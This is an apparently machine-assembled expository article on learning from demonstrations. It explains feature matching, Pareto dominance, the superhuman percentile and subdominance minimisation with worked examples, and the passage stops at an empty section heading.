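# When a Learned Policy Outperforms Its Human Demonstrators: Dominance, Superhuman Percentiles and Misspecified Objectives

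## Learning from demonstrations, and what "better than the demonstrator" can mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list following distance, speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians among the things a driver trades off. They say they drive competently but doubt they could write the trade-off down as a formula. A recording of someone driving well contains some information about how to make that trade-off. It also contains the driver's delays, slips and compromises, so a program that reproduced all of it would drive no better than the person it learned from.

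Some learned programs outperform the people who taught them, and researchers tend to call these programs superhuman. The word covers several claims of very different strength, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Trajectories, features and weights

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, analysed recordings of 20 people who each performed 300 pointing tasks with a computer mouse. In each task, the person had to move the cursor into a circle at least 200 pixels away, with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels. Software logged the cursor's position 100 times a second.

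Each such recording is a demonstration, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. A state here consists of the cursor's position, velocity and acceleration, both along the line from start to target and perpendicular to it. An action moves the cursor from one state to the next, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The aim is to learn a policy that also works for starting points and targets that nobody demonstrated.

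To compare trajectories, Ziebart and colleagues use six cost features, which are measured quantities they assume are better when smaller. These are squared position, squared velocity and squared acceleration in each of the two directions, each summed over the whole movement. The target is at position zero, so squared position grows with the cursor's distance from the target. Moving to the target faster lowers the summed squared position but raises the summed squared velocity. For example, crossing 450 pixels at constant speed in half a second instead of a full second roughly halves the summed squared position and doubles the summed squared velocity, from 2,025 to 4,050 in the units of the recording.

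Cost weights set the exchange rate between the features. Each feature $f_k$ gets a non-negative weight $w_k$, and the cost of a trajectory $\xi$ is the weighted sum

$$\text{cost}_w(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi).$$

A person in a hurry puts more weight on distance, and a person with a sore wrist puts more on speed. The learner receives the demonstrations and the list of features, but not the weights.

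### Copying the action or inferring the cost

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's recorded action from the state. It needs no simulator and no knowledge of the demonstrator's goal. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A slightly wrong action takes the cursor to a state that no demonstrator visited, where the model has no examples to go on, so its next error is likely to be larger.

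Cloning also limits how well a policy can perform. Ziebart and colleagues point out that, with several noisy demonstrators, cloning can generally do no better than reproduce their most common action. This may already beat a typical demonstrator if people's mistakes are scattered and the most common action is right, but it cannot remove a mistake that most people share. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limit to the training objective, because a cloned policy can at best be optimal at predicting people, and predicting them well does not guarantee good performance on the task.

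Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the demonstrator's goal, as cost weights under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. It then uses reinforcement learning or optimal control to compute a policy that does well under those weights. (Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Abbeel and Ng's version alternates between the two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

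The indirect route can need much less data. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of which only a few carried any reward. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a rule that copied the expert in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The expert was a computed optimal policy, so no learner could outperform it, and the result concerns only how quickly a learner approaches the expert's performance.

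### Why matching features means matching the average

Abbeel and Ng's method rests on an identity that is still in the textbooks; *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as the practical reformulation of the whole inverse problem. Suppose that a learned policy $\hat\pi$ has, on every feature, an expected value equal to the average over the $N$ demonstrations $\tilde\xi_1, \dots, \tilde\xi_N$:

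$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \hat\pi}[f_k(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Multiply both sides by $w_k$ and add up over the features. Because cost is linear in the features, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \hat\pi}[\text{cost}_w(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi_i).$$

The argument does not depend on the values of the weights, so it holds for any fixed weights, including the demonstrators' own unknown ones. The learner can therefore equal the demonstrators' performance without finding out what they were optimising. An approximate match is enough. If the two vectors of expected features are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, expected performance differs by at most $\epsilon$.

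The same equation rules out doing better. Suppose three invented demonstrations are scored on two features, distance cost and speed cost. Ann scores (4, 4), Ben scores (5, 3), and Carl, who lost sight of the cursor halfway, scores (12, 11). The average is (7, 6). A policy that matches it is worse than both Ann and Ben on each feature, so its total cost is higher than theirs for any positive weights. Without Carl, the target would have been (4.5, 3.5). His one bad recording makes the learned policy much worse, even though the guarantee still holds.

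The guarantee also requires the weights to be fixed across people. If each person has different weights, a policy that matches the average features may not match the average cost. Its cost will tend to be higher, because each person kept down whatever they cared about most and the matched policy does not.

Matching the demonstrator also involves no view of what counts as good. Abbeel and Ng recorded one of themselves driving a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policy reproduced that style, with a value of 0.133 on the collision feature against the human driver's 0.117. The algorithm had put a positive reward on collisions, whereas after a careful demonstration it put a negative one. A method that infers the sign of each weight from the driver provides no basis for calling fewer collisions an improvement.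 A feature becomes a cost feature only when somebody decides beforehand which direction is better.

Matching expected features also may not determine a unique policy, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, or a unique set of weights, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. The principle of maximum entropy is a common way to choose among them. The form that Ziebart and colleagues discuss treats demonstrations as noisy and assumes that a trajectory becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises.

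This opens a way past the average. One can fit the weights to the noisy demonstrations and then run the single cheapest trajectory under those weights, which, as Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge, may reach a lower cost than any of the people did. Their objection is to the weights. Very poor demonstrations are so improbable under the assumed noise that a handful of them can pull the weights a long way, and the optimised trajectory then strikes a different balance from the one the skilled people struck. Carl no longer sets the level of performance, but he still has a say in what the policy optimises. (Reward extrapolation, which often starts from demonstrations ranked by quality, is another way out.)

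### Why people can be beaten at all

If human demonstrations were optimal, a learner could at best match them. There are at least four reasons to think they usually aren't optimal, and each reason has different consequences for the learner.

*Towards a Deep(er) Understanding of Interaction through Modeling, Simulation, and Optimization* (2023) models mouse pointing with random errors in both the motor command and the perceived position, and attributes the trade-off between speed and accuracy to motor noise that depends on the strength of the command. A program that sets the cursor's position directly has no motor noise. The amount of noise one assumes also affects what one infers the human is minimising, even when the resulting models all produce recognisably human pointing. With noise in the model, a cost on effort during the movement, plus costs on distance and stability at its end, is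 enough to produce typical cursor movements. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) used a model without noise and had to penalise distance, velocity and acceleration at every step, because costs at the end alone could not explain the long correction people make near the target.

People also take time to react to the target. While a cursor sits still 450 pixels from its target, every hundredth of a second adds 202,500 to the summed squared distance without improving any other feature. Ziebart and colleagues removed these motionless stretches from the recordings before training and testing, which makes the human baseline stronger and the comparison fairer. They note that the removal is imperfect because some people drift slightly before they respond to the target.

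People's planning is limited too, though this matters more in long tasks than in a one-second hand movement. Herbert Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, wrote that the classical model of rational choice requires a person to know all the alternatives, be able to compute the consequences of each, and compare them using a consistent measure of utility. Real decision-makers have to search for alternatives and know the consequences only roughly.

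The last reason comes from Simon's account of what people do instead, which he called satisficing. A person forms an aspiration for how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

Shah and colleagues build their method on this idea. In their example, a novice who lands a simulated lunar lander without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing. The recording then shows what the novice was willing to accept, which may be worse than the best the novice could have done. Formally, a trajectory is acceptable if its cost stays below a threshold. Both the threshold and the weights in the cost may change from one demonstration to the next as the person tires or improves.

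This work assumes that demonstrators satisfice, meaning that they stop once a result is good enough. The method never estimates their aspirations, so its success would not show that the assumption is true. The assumption does affect how to interpret the demonstrations. If people aimed for the best and missed at random, their errors would scatter around a goal that a learner could hope to recover. Satisficers' choices may have no such centre, so it is safer to infer that they would also have accepted anything at least as good in every respect.

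### Five claims that share one word

The three invented demonstrations, Ann at (4, 4), Ben at (5, 3) and Carl at (12, 11), are enough to distinguish between the different claims called "superhuman".

| Claim about the policy | A policy for which it holds (distance cost, speed cost) |
|---|---|
| Better than the average demonstration | (6, 5), since the average is (7, 6) |
| Better than the best demonstrator on one score | (3, 9), if distance cost is the score |
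| No worse than a given share of demonstrations on every feature | (4.5, 3), for a share of two thirds: Ben and Carl |
| No worse than all demonstrations on every feature | (4, 3) |
| Better by what people actually want | The two numbers cannot settle it |

Beating the average is a weak claim when the quality of demonstrations varies. The policy at (6, 5) beats the average but is worse than two of the three people on both features. Ziebart and colleagues use a superhuman percentile to express the share of demonstrations a policy beats. Beating a large share doesn't imply beating the average, or the reverse. If two people score (10, 10) and a third scores (1, 1), where lower is better, a policy at (9, 9) is no worse than two thirds of them on every feature but worse than the average of (7, 7).

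A policy that beats a demonstrator on one score may still do worse on features the score omits. The policy at (3, 9) reaches the target sooner than Ann by moving far more violently than either she or Ben did.

Doing at least as well as every demonstrator on every feature is a much stronger condition. If the cost is a weighted sum of those features with non-negative weights, a policy that meets this condition has a cost no higher than that of any demonstration, and so no higher than the average. But there may be no such policy. Distance cost and speed cost trade off against each other, and if Ann and Ben have each found the best balance available for their own preferences, no policy can reach (4, 3). In the slides that accompany their paper, Ziebart and colleagues show the set of policies that beat everyone shrinking as demonstrations accumulate, and warn that it can become empty.

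Without further assumptions, none of the other claims implies that a policy is better by what people actually want. Suppose a menu lies on the straight line to the target and opens over the target whenever the cursor crosses it. People learn to steer around the menu, and their detours score worse on sideways position and sideways speed, but no feature records whether the menu opened. A policy that goes straight through can then be no worse than every demonstration on all six features and still be useless to anyone who wants to click the target. Conversely, a slow policy that avoids the menu might serve people better than any of the demonstrations without beating any of them on every feature.

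To connect the measured claims to what people want, we have to assume that less of each feature is better and that the features leave out nothing important. Shah and colleagues describe as mild their assumption that the demonstrator's cost is a positive linear function of the cost features, or of transformations that preserve their order. This puts few limits on the shape of the cost, but it still requires the demonstrator to care about nothing outside the list. Small omissions do limited damage, at least for a learner that matches features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the weighted features by a small amount in every state, their learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest such difference, but for a menu that covers the target, the difference is not small.

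## Dominating demonstrations on every feature: the superhuman percentile

Abbeel and Ng's method had to infer from the driver whether collisions were good or bad, so it learned to hit other cars from someone who was trying to hit them. An engineer could have told the program that collisions are bad. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) showed that a learner that knows which direction is better for each feature can outperform the demonstrator without knowing how much any feature matters.

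### Beating the average under the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the weights that make the policy compare as badly as possible with the demonstrations. Write $\bar f_k$ for the average of feature $k$ over the demonstrations. In terms of costs, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

$$v^* = \max_\pi \; \min_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_k w_k = 1} \; \sum_k w_k \left(\bar f_k - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[f_k(\xi)]\right).$$

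The term in brackets is the policy's lead over the average on feature $k$. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where this lead is smallest, so the learner in effect maximises its smallest lead. If the smallest lead is positive, the policy is better than the average on every feature and has a lower expected cost under any weights.

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then pick the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator's, so the learner gets at least zero.

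The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then moves weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end it returns a mixture, which picks one of the computed policies at random and follows it throughout. For $k$ features the number of rounds grows as $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's method. The mixture's expected cost is at most the demonstrator's cost minus $v^*$, plus a small error. Abbeel and Ng's method instead guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's, so its policy can't do much better either.

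Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with a three-lane road and features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both numbers, while Syed and Schapire's kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second. From this demonstrator, Syed and Schapire's method learned to drive at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road.

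The method produced the same results on all three features without any demonstrations, so the bad driver's recordings had no visible effect on the outcome. The improvement came from the engineer's knowledge of the signs. The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. If an engineer is unsure of a feature's sign and lists both the feature and its negation, no policy can outperform the demonstrator on both, so $v^*$ falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the demonstrator.

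### Why beating the average is not enough

Suppose five people each steer a robot arm to the same cup. Software records each movement's time and total jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changed. Lower is better on both. The (time, jerk) scores are A (4, 9), B (5, 5), C (8, 3), D (9, 9) and E (7, 7), and their average is (6.6, 6.6). A policy that scores (6, 6) beats this average on both features, and so under every choice of weights, but B beats the policy on both.

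Bad recordings can also change which policy the learner selects. Suppose the arm can achieve either (5, 4) or (7, 3.5). Against the average of the five recordings, (5, 4) leads by 1.6 and 2.6, while (7, 3.5) is behind on time, so Syed and Schapire's criterion selects (5, 4). Suppose a sixth person then wandered off in the middle of the task and scored (33, 9), which moves the average to (11, 7). The leads of (5, 4) are now 6 and 3, and those of (7, 3.5) are 4 and 3.5. The criterion now selects (7, 3.5) because its smaller lead is 3.5 rather than 3, and the learned policy becomes slower than B, whose time it used to match.

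Ziebart and colleagues object that when the quality of demonstrations varies widely, methods that match or beat averages will accept a worse result against the good demonstrations in exchange for a larger gain against the bad ones. They propose comparing the policy with each demonstration separately.

### The definition and what it guarantees

A trajectory $\xi$ Pareto dominates a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ if $f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi)$ for every feature $k$, which we can write as $f(\xi) \preceq f(\tilde\xi)$. Ziebart and colleagues call a system with behaviour $\xi$ $\gamma$-superhuman for the features $f$ if

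$$P\big(f(\xi) \preceq f(\tilde\xi)\big) \ge \gamma,$$

where $\tilde\xi$ is a random draw from the population of human demonstrations. On a finite set of recordings, the superhuman percentile is the share of them that the policy dominates.

The definition matters because of a short theorem. If $\xi$ dominates demonstration $\tilde\xi_i$, then $\xi$ costs no more than $\tilde\xi_i$ under any non-negative weights. To prove this, take any weights $w_k \ge 0$. Multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, and so does adding inequalities together:

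$$f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \;\text{ for all } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_k f_k(\xi) \le w_k f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \;\text{ for all } k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{cost}_w(\xi) \le \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi_i).$$

The result holds for all non-negative weights, including those of whoever gave demonstration $i$. It treats each demonstration separately and never averages over people, so each person can have different weights. Feature matching loses its guarantee when people's weights differ.

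The converse also holds. If the policy fails to dominate a demonstration, there are weights under which the demonstration is cheaper. Failure means that $f_j(\xi) > f_j(\tilde\xi)$ for some feature $j$. Put a weight of one on feature $j$ and zero on the rest, and the demonstration costs less. It would be odd for someone to care about only one feature, but the argument doesn't need that. Give every other feature a small positive weight $\delta$. The demonstration is still cheaper as long as

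$$\delta \sum_{k \ne j} \big(f_k(\tilde\xi) - f_k(\xi)\big) < f_j(\xi) - f_j(\tilde\xi),$$

and some positive $\delta$ always satisfies this, because the right-hand side is positive. Together, the two directions are an instance of a standard fact in convex optimisation, which the reference page *Farkas' lemma* gives in this form: a vector has no negative entries exactly when its product with every non-negative vector is non-negative.

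So $\gamma$ is the share of demonstrations for which no non-negative weights give the person's behaviour a lower cost than the policy's. Ziebart and colleagues describe the gap between two methods' percentiles as the additional share of test demonstrations for which no such weights exist.

Shah and colleagues extend the guarantee to satisficers, whose demonstrations cost less than some threshold $\nu$. A trajectory that dominates such a demonstration satisfies

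$$\text{cost}_w(\xi) \le \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi) < \nu,$$

so the person would accept it too, and the learner needs to know neither $w$ nor $\nu$. The argument covers standards for a whole trajectory. It doesn't cover a person who also has a standard for some part of it, such as the last second before the arm touches the cup, because a trajectory can have lower totals overall and still be worse in that second.

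### Five demonstrations worked through

Take the policy at (5, 4) and the original five recordings.

| Demonstration | Time | Jerk | Does the policy at (5, 4) dominate it? | Other demonstrations it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | No, A is faster | D |
| B | 5 | 5 | Yes | D, E |
| C | 8 | 3 | No, C is smoother | D |
| D | 9 | 9 | Yes | None |
| E | 7 | 7 | Yes | D |

The policy beats the average on both features and dominates three of the five demonstrations, so its superhuman percentile is 60%.

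The superhuman percentile differs from an everyday percentile. A runner at the 60th percentile is slower than 40% of runners, but neither A nor C is better than the policy overall. A is one unit faster than the policy and five units less smooth, so it is better only for someone who weights time more than five times as heavily as jerk. C is better only for someone who weights jerk more than three times as heavily as time. If time and jerk matter equally, the policy beats all five demonstrations, scoring 9 against 10 for the best of them, B (lower is better).

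The 60% is the worst case over everything the five people might have wanted, including that A cared almost only about speed and C almost only about smoothness. If all five shared the same weights, whatever those were, the policy could lose to A or to C but not to both, so it would be guaranteed to do at least as well as four of the five, or 80%.

### How often people dominate each other

Whether 60% is a lot depends on how often the people dominate each other. There are 20 ways to pick one of the five demonstrations and compare it with a different one. The last column of the table lists five cases of dominance, which gives a rate of 25%. Shah and colleagues divide the policy's rate by this human rate:

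$$\text{relative acceptance rate} = \frac{P(\text{the policy's trajectory dominates a demonstration})}{P(\text{one demonstration dominates another})} = \frac{0.60}{0.25} = 2.4.$$

The policy dominates a randomly chosen demonstration 2.4 times as often as another person's demonstration does.

The correction is needed because the human rate depends heavily on the number of features. If the features are unrelated across people and there are no ties, one person beats another on any given feature half the time and on all $K$ features with probability $1/2^K$. That is 25% for two features and 1.6% for six. Real features are usually related. The human rate rises if clumsy people do badly on everything and falls if people do worse on one feature in order to do better on another. Either way, a percentile of 20% could be poor on a task with two features and remarkable on a task with six.

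Without ties, the human rate cannot exceed 50%, because two demonstrations can't dominate each other. A policy that dominates every demonstration therefore has a relative rate of at least 2, and of 4 in the five-person example. If no demonstration dominates any other, the human rate is zero and the relative rate is undefined.

Ties affect the result in small samples. The policy ties with B on time, and A ties with D on jerk. If dominance required a strict improvement on every feature, the policy's percentile would drop to 40%, the human rate to 20% and the relative rate to 2. Exact ties are rare when the features are continuous measurements such as summed squared speed.

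### Why few behaviours, and fewer people, score highly

Ziebart and colleagues argue that the ideal goal of imitation learning, and of artificial intelligence in general, is behaviour that dominates all human behaviours. Such behaviour may not exist, as the example of Ann and Ben showed. With the robot arm, dominating all five people requires a score of (4, 3) or better, where 4 is A's time and 3 is C's jerk.

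A new demonstration can only lower the lowest value of a feature or leave it unchanged, so the set of policies that dominate everyone can shrink but never grow. A sixth person at (6, 2) would lower the requirement from (4, 3) to (4, 2), even though that person is slower than both A and B.

The shrinking slows as recordings accumulate. If the recordings are independent draws from the same population and there are no ties, the next one after $N$ recordings has a probability of $1/(N+1)$ of setting a new minimum on a given feature, and of at most $K/(N+1)$ of setting one on any of $K$ features. With 20 recordings of a task and six features, as in the mouse-pointing experiment, that is at most 29%. A policy that dominates everyone recorded so far may therefore not dominate the next person, which is why Ziebart and colleagues train policies to beat the demonstrations by a margin.

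Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, apply the definition to decisions about people, such as predictions of who will reoffend. They replace time and jerk with a classifier's error rate and three measures of how differently it treats two groups. They observe that if dominance has to be strict, at most a share $1 - \gamma$ of human decision-makers can be $\gamma$-superhuman, so few people can meet the standard when $\gamma$ is high.

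Among the people who are $\gamma$-superhuman, at least one dominates nobody else in that group, because strict dominance can't be circular. This person dominates at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, all of whom are outside the group. The group is therefore at most a share $1 - \gamma$ of the population.

The real number is often much lower than this limit, because in many pairs of people neither dominates the other. At $\gamma = 60\%$ the limit would allow two of the five people in the example to qualify, but none does, since even B, who does best, strictly dominates only D and E. Memarrast and colleagues conclude from the limit that a system whose decisions are $\gamma$-superhuman more than $1 - \gamma$ of the time has exceeded what any population of humans can achieve.

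Their conclusion depends on the strictness condition. Under the original definition, where ties count, a policy that replayed B's movement exactly would dominate B, D and E and score 60%, the same as the policy at (5, 4). A percentile computed on the training recordings can therefore be high because the policy memorised a good demonstration. Computing it on held-out recordings mostly removes this problem.

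### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is valid for any numbers, but it tells us something about people only under three assumptions.

- The features are complete. Memarrast and colleagues say that the measures should ideally cover the preferences of everyone with a stake in the decisions, and they warn that their classifier is oblivious to any idea of fairness outside the list.
- The signs are right. Less of each feature is better for every demonstrator, or at least no worse.
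- Cost never falls when a feature rises, whatever the values of the other features.

The last assumption can be relaxed. Memarrast and colleagues point out that the guarantee extends beyond weighted sums to any cost function that never decreases as the measures increase. The same percentile therefore covers a person who judges a movement by whichever of time and jerk is worse, and a person who doesn't care about time until it passes ten seconds. Weighted sums already include the extreme preferences that make dominance necessary, so the wider class doesn't make the test any harder to pass.

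The assumption about signs is the hardest one to satisfy for a quantity that can be either too large or too small. A car that follows too closely is dangerous, and one that stays too far back holds up traffic. The engineer would have to replace following distance with the deviation from a preferred distance, which must be known and may differ between drivers. Syed and Schapire's hedge of listing both a feature and its negation helps little here, because a policy would have to match a demonstration's value exactly to dominate it on both, and the percentile would fall to the share of ties.

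The basic theory also assumes that the same actions always lead to the same outcome. If chance plays a part, a demonstration may have scored badly because the person was unlucky. In such cases, Ziebart and colleagues suggest comparing expected features, estimated by averaging repeated recordings of the same person. They leave open what to do when there are only one or two recordings per person, which is common.

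None of these assumptions requires the demonstrators to be skilled or even well-intentioned. A policy could easily dominate the driver who aimed at other cars. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that if the human decisions were not an honest attempt at fairness, a classifier could beat them on every fairness measure and still be unfair.

### Knowing the goals instead of the errors

The usual way to learn from demonstrators of uneven skill is to model their mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a common version, in which all the demonstrators share one hidden reward but each has their own level of noise or confidence. The learner finds the reward and noise levels that together make the recorded demonstrations most probable. Some recent methods also estimate each demonstrator's expertise and give more reliable people more influence on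 the result.

Ziebart and colleagues have two objections to this approach. Models of specific human biases come mostly from simple laboratory tasks, and it is unclear which of them would apply to something like driving. They also cite work showing that a program generally cannot infer the right error model from behaviour without strong assumptions. The fast, jerky movement in the recording of A, for example, is equally consistent with someone who cared only about speed and executed the movement perfectly and with someone who wanted to be smooth and failed. These explanations imply opposite lessons for the learner, which can't tell from the recording alone which one is right.

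Dominance avoids the question, because a policy that is at least as fast and at least as smooth as A is at least as good under either explanation. Nobody has to decide whether D was careless, tired or unlucky. Dominance also suits settings where people disagree about the goal itself. In their slides, Memarrast and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where the computer science and civil engineering departments may disagree about what is fair. Even if we knew what each department wanted, we would still need a way to rank their wishes, unless we looked for a decision that both prefer to the current one.

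This does require less knowledge of human error, as claimed, but it requires more knowledge of human goals, because someone has to write down everything that matters, with the correct signs, before the learner sees any data. That seems reasonable for moving a cursor but much less so for driving, where demonstrations were used in the first place because the objective was hard to write down.

The approach also gives up information, because dominance doesn't determine whether the policy at (5, 4) is better than A. A learner with a correct error model could estimate the weights and make that comparison. Memarrast and colleagues concede that when people can specify the trade-off they want, or careful questioning can bring it out, a classifier optimised for that trade-off should do better than theirs.

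Adding a feature can lower the superhuman percentile or leave it unchanged but can never raise it, because each feature is another way for the policy to fail to dominate a demonstration. An engineer who lists every feature that could matter, for fear of leaving one out, may therefore lower the percentile. Removing features has the opposite effect. If the engineer deletes jerk from the example and keeps only time, the policy at (5, 4) also dominates C, and its superhuman percentile rises from 60% to 80% even though the arm moves the same way.

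## Training a policy to dominate its demonstrators

The superhuman percentile is a reasonable way to grade a finished policy, but it is hard to train on directly. Most training methods make many small changes to a policy and keep those that improve its score, but a small change usually leaves the percentile unchanged. The robot-arm policy that scores 5 on time and 4 on jerk dominates three of the five demonstrations. If training cut its time from 5 to 4.1, it would still dominate only those three, and its percentile would stay at 60%. Cutting the last tenth would raise the percentile to 80%, because at (4, 4) the policy also dominates A. At (5, 4), the percentile therefore gives a learner no sign that going faster is worthwhile. Memarrast and colleagues cite this discontinuity as one reason $\gamma$ is difficult to maximise.

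The percentile also includes no margin for new demonstrations and doesn't distinguish a near miss from a bad one. To address these problems, Ziebart and colleagues replace the percentile with a quantity that changes smoothly and includes a margin.

### Subdominance

Subdominance measures how far a policy falls short of dominating a demonstration by a set margin. On a single feature $k$, it is

$$\text{subdom}^k(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \Big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big) + \beta_k\Big]_+,$$

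where $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The slope $\alpha_k$ controls how quickly the penalty grows as the policy gets worse on the feature, and $\beta_k$ sets the margin. Ziebart and colleagues fix $\beta_k$ at 1 and learn the slopes. The penalty then reaches zero once the policy beats the demonstration by $1/\alpha_k$, so a steeper slope means a narrower margin.

With both slopes at 1, the policy has to beat each demonstration by one unit on time and one unit on jerk. The policy at (5, 4) gets these penalties:

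| Demonstration | Time | Jerk | Penalty on time | Penalty on jerk | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 1.0. B contributes to it even though the policy dominates B, because the policy only ties with B on time.

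The last column adds the penalties across features. Ziebart and colleagues also define a version that takes the largest penalty instead. Both versions give the same values in this table because no demonstration has a positive penalty on both features. But a policy at (6, 6), which is one unit worse than B on each feature, has a subdominance against B of 4 if we add the penalties and 2 if we take the larger one.

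Reducing the mean subdominance raises the lower bound on the percentile $\gamma$. If the policy loses to a demonstration on any feature, the penalty on that feature is more than 1. Each demonstration that the policy fails to dominate therefore adds more than 1 to the total, and no demonstration adds less than zero, so the mean subdominance is at least $1 - \gamma$, the fraction of demonstrations that the policy fails to dominate. The bound is loose in the example, where the mean is 1.0 but this fraction is only 40%.

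Without the margin, the summed version equals the largest amount by which the policy's cost could exceed the demonstration's when each weight is between zero and $\alpha_k$. In Syed and Schapire's game, the opponent chooses one set of weights to use against the average of all the demonstrations, but here the opponent can choose a new set for each demonstration, so doing much better than a bad demonstration can't make up for doing worse than a good one.

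Subdominance can also use ratios in place of differences:

$$\text{relsubdom}^k(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \left[\alpha_k\left(\frac{f_k(\xi)}{f_k(\tilde\xi)} - 1\right) + \beta_k\right]_+.$$

With $\beta_k = 1$ and a slope of 5, the policy has to score at least 20% lower than the demonstration. Ratios are useful when tasks differ in size. For example, moving a cursor across the whole screen produces much larger summed squares than moving it a short way. When Ziebart and colleagues compared a long and a short pointing task using differences, the margins were tight for the long task and far too wide for the short one. The long task had fewer demonstrations inside its margins, but they had too much influence on the learned weights. With ratios, the two tasks had similar margins and influence.

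### The 2022 algorithm, step by step

A policy has to work for starting points and targets that nobody demonstrated, so Ziebart and colleagues learn cost weights that can generate a movement for any task. Their method, minimally subdominant inverse optimal control, looks for weights $w$ whose cheapest trajectory $\xi^*(w)$ has the lowest mean subdominance:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{subdom}_\alpha\big(\xi^*(w), \tilde\xi_i\big).$$

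A small penalty on steep slopes keeps the margins wide when the policy can dominate every demonstration. The algorithm repeats four steps until the weights and slopes converge.

1. Compute the optimal behaviour for the current weights, using optimal control or reinforcement learning. Suppose the arm can achieve only (5, 4) or (7, 3.5). With equal weights these cost 9 and 10.5, so the algorithm picks (5, 4).

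2. Find the support demonstrations for each feature, which are the ones the policy has not yet beaten by more than the margin. With slopes of 1, these are A and B on time (scores of 6 or less) and B and C on jerk (scores of 5 or less).

3. Update the slopes. A feature's slope rises for each support demonstration that the policy beats and falls for each one that beats the policy, in proportion to the gap. On jerk, the policy beats B by 1 and loses to C by 1, so the slope stays at 1. On time, it ties with B and loses to A by 1, so the slope falls. It stops at ½, where the margin has widened to 2 and just reaches E, which the policy beats by exactly 2. The mean subdominance drops from 1.0 to 0.9.

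4. Update the cost weights. In the simplest version, the algorithm multiplies a feature's weight by $e^{\eta\alpha_k}$ once for each of its support demonstrations, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Time now has three support demonstrations with a slope of ½ and jerk has two with a slope of 1, so the exponents add up to 1.5$\eta$ and 2$\eta$. The weight on jerk grows slightly faster.

The algorithm then returns to the first step with the new weights. In this example, (5, 4) remains optimal until jerk weighs more than four times as much as time. A feature without support demonstrations gains no weight, as happened with sideways movement in the cursor experiment.

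The weight update in the last step is a shortcut because it ignores that raising the weight on one feature can also change other features. Ziebart and colleagues describe a more exact update that changes each weight slightly, recomputes the optimal behaviour and measures how every feature changes. This takes more computation, but both updates work on tasks where small changes in the weights can make the behaviour change abruptly.

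Memarrast and colleagues later showed how to compute the best slope directly. Their method sorts the demonstrations on a feature from best to worst and adds them one at a time until their running average is at least as high as the policy's score. The margin should reach exactly to the last demonstration added. For time, the running averages are 4, 4.5 and 5.33, so the margin reaches E, at 7, and is 2 units wide. For jerk, the averages are 3 and 4, so the margin reaches B and is 1 unit wide. These widths give the same slopes as before.

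The slopes also indicate how hard each feature is to improve. When Memarrast and colleagues trained a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the slope for the error rate was 62.6, which corresponds to a margin of 1.6 percentage points. The slope for one of the fairness measures was 4.98, a margin of about 20 points. They think the steepest slopes arose because the demonstrations were already optimised for those measures, which left little room to beat them.

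### Why poor demonstrations drop out

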